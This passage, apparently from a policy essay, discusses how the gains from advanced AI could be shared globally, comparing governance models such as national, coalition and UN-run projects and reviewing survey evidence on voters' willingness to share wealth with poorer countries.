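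MacAskill admits that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to keep one country from making all the decisions. The United States has a reason to offer the Netherlands a seat because the Netherlands can threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, whereas the farmer's country has nothing comparable to withhold.

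### One government or all of them

Forethought accepts that a project run by the American government alone would be less bureaucratic than either plan and perhaps better at keeping secrets. But secrecy weakens the democratic control that is supposed to justify a national project. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman learned about it only after he became president. A leader with sole control of advanced AI might also use it to avoid elections altogether.

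A project run by the United Nations would be the most inclusive. Forethought thinks it would have more legitimacy than a small coalition and be more likely to include China, but expects concessions to authoritarian governments and deadlock in the Security Council. Bostrom adds that staff from nearly 200 countries would find it hard to keep the technology secret, and that a treaty might come too late. He doubts that governments and companies leading in AI would give up their lead to join.

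Even if they did, giving every government a seat wouldn't give every person a voice. If each country had one vote, Tuvalu would count as much as India, and dictators would vote on behalf of people who never chose them. If the farmer's government is a democracy, this arrangement would still give her far more influence than the other plans. If it isn't, an open company that a charity could buy into might represent her better than her ambassador.

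### Would a democratic lead protect everyone?

People who want a few democracies to stay ahead in AI don't have to argue that their own citizens matter more. They can say that the lead protects everyone, including people in countries without access. Forethought comes close to this view, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, or could escape its makers' control.
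2. A developer with rivals close behind can't afford to stop and fix such problems, but one with a long lead can.
3. Somebody will lead, and a group of democracies would probably use its lead with more restraint than a dictatorship would.
4. So everyone is safer if democracies stay ahead, even if that means keeping chips and models from others.

Goodin's account would allow national control on these terms, and if the argument works, the people left out could accept it too.

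The second step is the strongest. A few months to test a system before the next one arrives could prevent a disaster that no later rule could undo. The case against spreading the most dangerous capabilities is also good. Dennis and colleagues note that once developers release a model for anyone to download, they can't recall it. If someone used such a model to make a disease, poor countries would probably suffer most, because they have fewer hospitals. The farmer therefore has her own reasons to want developers to restrict access to some models.

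But this reason applies only to dangerous capabilities. A company could withhold a model that can design viruses and still offer a version that diagnoses malaria. Dennis and colleagues describe "structured access", in which people use a system through the developer's servers and the developer limits what they can do with it. They also suggest starting with internet connections and narrow tools for health and farming, which carry little risk.

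The third step depends on which democracies lead and how they behave. Forethought argues that a coalition is safer than one country because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. That is plausible, but it doesn't support one country leading alone. The June order shut out Canadians and Britons as well as Russians, so it protected an American lead rather than a democratic one.

If the lead is about six and a half months, as one estimate had it, the leader has little time for caution. Chinese companies may also have trained recent models on chips that the United States bars from export to China, according to research that Singh reports. If so, the controls deny other countries access to chips while providing less safety than their defenders hope.

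### Races

A lead can also provoke the race it is meant to prevent. A government that expects a rival to gain permanent military superiority has a strong reason to hurry and cut corners on safety. Bostrom hopes that foreign shareholders would be less desperate because they would profit from the leader's success, but he accepts that this is nowhere near enough to make China give up its own projects.

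Sharing can make a race less likely or more likely, depending on what the leader shares. Suppose a country that is behind has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and competing costs it 5, so competing is worth 5 on average. If the leader reliably pays 10 to any country that stays out, staying out is better. If the leader instead shares its technology and raises the other country's chance of winning to 30%, competing is worth 25 and the country will race. Dennis and colleagues cite formal models of AI competition in which the same danger arises.

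The payment works only if the other country believes it will be paid. If it thinks there is just a 30% chance that the leader will pay, the offer is worth 3 to it and it will race anyway. A leader that wants others not to race therefore has a selfish reason to make its promises hard to break, for example by giving foreigners shares in advance or building data centres on their territory.

### Who can object?

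Even if the lead made everyone safer, the leader would still have unchecked power over others, which republican philosophers call domination. The nine founders in the Intelsat plan would check one another, which should make abuse less likely. But outsiders would have no check on the nine, so the nine would still dominate them.

The June order shows how much access depends on having someone to complain to. Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company, and a customer sued. The order lasted 18 days. A clinic in the farmer's country would have had no such contacts, and its government would have had to ask for access as a favour.

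Blocking a model may sometimes be right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the government should be able to stop a model if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with safeguards against favouritism. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the June letter "standardless" by comparison. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finished a framework for the most advanced models in August but declined to publish it. Without a published standard, a foreign hospital can't know what might make it lose access, and its government can't argue that an order breaks the rules.

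Poor countries have little part in writing such rules. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations study of seven international agreements on AI, which found that the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies with about 9% of the world's people, had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. Under the Intelsat plan, a government would need to provide more than 1% of the investment to sit on the board, which would be more than $10 billion if the project cost $1 trillion.

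The original Intelsat had a partial remedy, a second body in which each country had one vote regardless of its investment. An AI project could have a similar assembly that decides whether a country loses its good standing. Members could keep the model secure and still give the farmer's government a vote before anyone cut off its clinics' access. Voting would not reveal how to build a weapon, so the security case for secrecy gives no reason to refuse that government a vote.

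## Would voters accept sharing with other countries?

Most ways of sending AI money abroad would need approval from Congress, as would any treaty that gave the farmer's government a vote. Members of Congress answer to American voters, and the farmer can't vote in their elections. Surveys suggest that people in rich countries are less hostile to sharing than they assume others there are, though few of them think about it much.

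### How people divide money

The best evidence on how strongly people favour compatriots comes from *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025), which used a Gallup survey of about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Respondents imagined that they had earned $1,000 and had to divide all of it between two other people. In one question, the two were a random stranger from their own country and a random stranger from anywhere in the world, with the same standard of living. On average across countries, respondents allocated about $625 to the compatriot and $375 to the other stranger.

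The interviewers told some people to do what was morally right. Those people favoured the closer person almost as much as people who heard no mention of morality, so most people who favour those closer to them seem to think it is right.

When Cappelen and colleagues averaged answers to this question with answers to others about family, friends and neighbours, people in China, India and Israel gave the more distant person about 26% of the money, while Ethiopians gave 46%. People in rich countries were no more generous to foreigners than people in poor ones. But nationality explained only about 8% of the variation between individuals, so two people from the same country often differed more than the average Chinese and Ethiopian participants did.

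Under the logarithmic assumption about the value of money, which Cappelen and colleagues also use, someone who splits $1,000 this way counts a benefit to a compatriot about 1.7 times as much as the same benefit to a foreigner. In the example of countries A and B, A's government needed a weight of at least 15 to justify keeping its whole $4 trillion gain. With a weight of 1.7, it would have to send B the whole gain and some of its previous income.

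Hardly any electorate would vote for that. One likely reason is that nobody in the survey could keep any of the $1,000, whereas voters in A would be giving up money they thought of as theirs. People also expect something different from a government than from themselves. In the same survey, even the people who divided the money most evenly agreed on average that the national government should focus on helping the poor at home rather than elsewhere, with a mean answer between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". That fits Davis's view that compatriots have special reasons to help each other mainly when they act through shared institutions.

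### Would people pay for a global scheme?

Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, surveyed 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain about a worldwide cap on carbon emissions. Polluting companies would have to buy permits, and the proceeds would fund an equal monthly payment to everyone on Earth. According to CNRS News' *Citizens of the world on the same wavelength*, the payment was €30, and the researchers told people what the scheme would cost the average person in their country, net of the payment. For Americans this was $85 a month. Still, 54% of Americans and 76% of Europeans supported the scheme.

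The climate scheme would cost the average American $85 a month, or $1,020 a year. That equals the payment each American would get from Sanders's fund at his own valuation, the most generous AI dividend on offer. About half of Americans said they would support the scheme, but this probably overstates support for sharing AI money, because the scheme would also limit warming, which helps the people who pay. When people explained their views in their own words, about a quarter mentioned the environment and only a tenth mentioned poverty.

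People may claim to support generous policies because it sounds good. To test this, Fabre and colleagues gave some people a short list of policies and asked only how many they supported, so nobody had to reveal which ones. Others got the same list with the climate scheme added. If the second group's average is 0.6 higher, about 60% of people support the scheme. This method put support at 62%, compared with 65% when the researchers asked directly, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In Europe, 69% were willing to sign a petition for the scheme, 7 percentage points fewer than said they supported it.

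Hearing arguments about the scheme reduced support more than answering in private did. When the researchers showed some Americans three arguments for the scheme and six against, support fell by 11 percentage points. Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, compares this to the real fall in support for the Green New Deal, an American climate programme, after politicians started fighting over it. A drop of that size would leave most Europeans in favour, but the scheme could lose its majority in the United States, where only 26% of Trump voters backed it to begin with. In Fabre's own 2025 survey, which also told people how much prices would rise, 49% of Americans accepted the scheme.

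### How much would they send?

Fabre surveyed 12,001 people in eleven rich countries and asked them to divide the revenue from a global tax on fortunes above $5 million. Given four domestic uses and one foreign one, they gave an average of 17.5% to schools, health care and clean energy in low-income countries. Country averages ranged from 14% in Japan to 21% in Spain and Saudi Arabia, and 87% of people gave something. In the earlier survey by Fabre and colleagues, where the only alternative was health care and education at home, the average was about a third.

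The table applies these answers to A's $4 trillion gain. In the first row, each person in B gets 60 cents for every dollar a person in A gets, the same ratio people used to divide the $1,000.

| How A's voters divide the gain | Sent to B | Income per person in B |
|---|---|---|
| As people divided $1,000 between two strangers | $2.8 trillion | about $15,100 |
| As people divided a tax between two uses | $1.3 trillion | about $11,300 |
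| As people divided a tax among five uses | $0.7 trillion | $9,750 |

A global minimum of $10,000 would need $0.8 trillion, so whether voters met it would depend on how the ballot paper described the choice. All three figures may also be too high for an AI dividend, because sharing a dividend would mean smaller cheques for the voters themselves, whereas nobody could keep the $1,000 and only rich people would pay the tax.

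Few voters would bring up sharing with other countries on their own. Before people knew what the survey was about, Fabre asked them open questions about their worries, their wishes and the issues they thought were neglected. They mostly wrote about the cost of living and their health, and almost nobody wished for global redistribution. When people later chose between imaginary election programmes, adding a tax on millionaires that partly funded poor countries made a programme 4 points more likely to win, and cutting aid made it 4 points less likely. Both effects were a little smaller than the average policy's, which was about 6 points.

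The countries with the most to share may be the least willing to share it. *Income and Preferences for International Redistribution* (2025) compares attitudes to an international system of taxes and payments in 29 countries. Support was lower in richer countries, and among richer people within the same country. An AI boom alone is unlikely to make Americans more willing to share, though these results don't prove that a country becomes less generous as it grows richer.

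### Opinion on AI money

Most Americans like the idea of sharing AI wealth among themselves. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that 65% of Americans, and 62% of Republicans, want everyone to receive a direct financial benefit from it. In a Verasight poll of 1,690 adults, 69% wanted AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to TechRadar's *The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors*. Just Capital's "everyone" presumably means everyone in the United States, and neither result shows whether people would support a fund that also paid foreigners.

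*Built on Shared Knowledge* comes closer to the farmer's question. For it, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Windfall Trust surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries. Asked why people should share in AI's benefits, 46% chose the answer that AI is built on shared human knowledge, which is one of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments. Another 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose payment for personal data. Asked where a global fund should start, 64% said in the poorest regions, even if AI hadn't caused the poverty there.

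The respondents were internet users, and two-thirds were under 35, so they don't represent the world's population. The questions about a global fund also assumed that it would exist, so respondents could answer them even if they preferred a national one. A better test would offer Americans a choice between $1,000 a year each and $825 a year each, with the other $175 going to people in the poorest countries.

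### Does solidarity need a nation?

David Miller and other defenders of nationality would not be surprised if the $825 option lost. A healthy 30-year-old pays for a stranger's hip operation partly because she trusts that strangers will pay for hers one day. They argue that people can trust millions of strangers in this way only if they feel they belong together, and that a shared nation gives them this feeling. The world as a whole has nothing like it. If the argument is right, a generous global scheme would soon lose support, and politicians who weakened national feeling to promote it could damage the welfare state at home.

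German history seems to support this. In the 1990s, western Germany sent the former East roughly 4% of its output every year, while the European Union's whole budget is about 1% of its members' income, and only part of that goes to poorer regions. West Germans were far more generous to East Germans than to Poles. But by then they also shared a state with East Germans, so the example supports Blake and Nagel as much as it does Miller.

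Cappelen and colleagues' data allow a more direct test of whether favouring compatriots over foreigners sustains the welfare state. If it did, the people who favoured compatriots most should be the keenest to reduce inequality at home, but they were no keener than anyone else. People who treated strangers in their own country almost as well as their family and friends were keener. Miller could fairly say that people learn to do this by belonging to a nation. But these people also tended to be more generous to foreigners, which is hard to explain if solidarity at home depends on favouring compatriots.

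In *What explains preferences for redistribution?*, Bonnet, Ciani and colleagues compare several explanations of support for redistribution in Germany, Italy, Japan, Slovenia, Britain and the United States. They find that people who see immigrants as a threat support redistribution much less. Social capital, roughly people's trust in and connections with each other, matters less than this perceived threat. The finding could mean that hostility to outsiders damages the welfare state, but it also fits the nationalist view that immigration has weakened the shared identity on which the welfare state relied.

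These surveys don't show what would happen without nations, since all the respondents grew up in a country that was already a nation or was trying to become one. But the evidence counts against the claim that caring about foreigners makes people care less about compatriots.

### Why governments cut aid that voters say they like

Foreign aid is the closest thing we have to a practical test, and governments have been cutting it. According to the OECD, aid from rich countries fell by 7.1% in real terms in 2024, to 0.33% of their national income, after five years of growth. In February 2025 Britain announced it would cut its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to spend more on defence, while the United States was cancelling most of USAID's programmes.

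Yet in Fabre's 2025 survey, at least 70% of people who had a view accepted the proposal that rich countries should give 0.7%. *Demanding Results* (2025), a Rockefeller Foundation poll of 36,405 adults in 34 countries, found that most people want nations to work together even if it means compromising on some national interests. But support may now be weakening. In Novara Media's *Rich People Are Becoming Less Willing to Help With the World's Problems*, Hassan Damluji, director of the campaign group Global Nation, describes a sharp one-year fall in public solidarity and calls such drops "very rare and worrying".

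The people who lose from the aid cuts can't vote in American elections, which explains the cuts more simply than the nationalist reading that people won't keep paying for strangers abroad. A politician who cuts American pensions faces tens of millions of angry pensioners at the next election, but a mother in Malawi whose clinic closes can't vote against anyone in Washington. The American voters who would have kept her clinic open mostly vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries.

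Support for aid also depends on its conditions. In the survey by Fabre and colleagues, 62% wanted their country to give more, but only 17% wanted this unconditionally. Among those who set conditions, 73% wanted to be sure that the money reached people in need, 67% wanted recipient countries to respect climate targets and human rights, and 48% wanted other rich countries to give more too.

### What a vote can and can't settle

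If three of four friends sharing a restaurant bill vote, in the fourth's absence, that he should pay for everything, the vote doesn't make him owe the money. A referendum in A on whether to share with B has the same problem, because B's people would have the most at stake and no vote. The problem also applies to support for sharing. In Fabre's survey, 81% of people accepted a tax on billionaires, but that doesn't prove that billionaires owe it.

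Public opinion can still show which principles people find reasonable. Fabre and colleagues asked people what their country's diplomats should defend in climate negotiations. Only 11% chose national interests even at the expense of global justice, 30% chose global justice, and 38% chose national interests as far as global justice allows. The last answer is close to Tan's view, though it doesn't specify how much global justice requires.

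Votes matter more directly for what a government may do. If an American president signed away a third of the country's AI revenue without asking Congress, citizens would have a serious complaint even if the farmer was owed the money, because they have a right to govern themselves through their own institutions. They would not have the same complaint about a treaty that the Senate had ratified. Democracies often bind themselves this way, for example when a constitution stops a majority from seizing a minority's property. A treaty gives weaker protection, since a later government can withdraw from it more easily than it can rewrite a constitution.

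Most of the people Fabre surveyed agreed that helping countries in need is the right thing to do, but only a minority thought rich countries had a historical responsibility to help, and reparations for colonialism and slavery had no majority support overall. A campaign for sharing AI gains would therefore probably do better to talk about need and shared knowledge than about past wrongs. Scheffler's reparative duties would be no less real, and a Filipino campaigner might reasonably refuse to leave them out.

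Supporters could also tell voters what other voters think. In every country Fabre surveyed, people underestimated how many of their fellow citizens backed the climate scheme, typically by 16 percentage points. Politicians may be making the same mistake.

The conditions that voters attach to aid suggest how to enforce a sharing agreement. A fund could publish every payment and let outside auditors trace it. Each country could promise a basic contribution and a larger one that took effect only when others paid theirs. Full membership is not essential for public support. Acceptance of a wealth tax that partly funded poor countries fell only from 74% to 68% when Fabre described it as covering some countries instead of all of them.

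The demand that recipients respect human rights is harder to meet without hurting the wrong people. If the farmer lives under a government that jails its critics, cutting off her country would punish her for something she may oppose. Paying her directly would avoid this. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 67% of respondents wanted a global AI fund to pay cash straight to people, and only 9% chose grants to governments or better public services.
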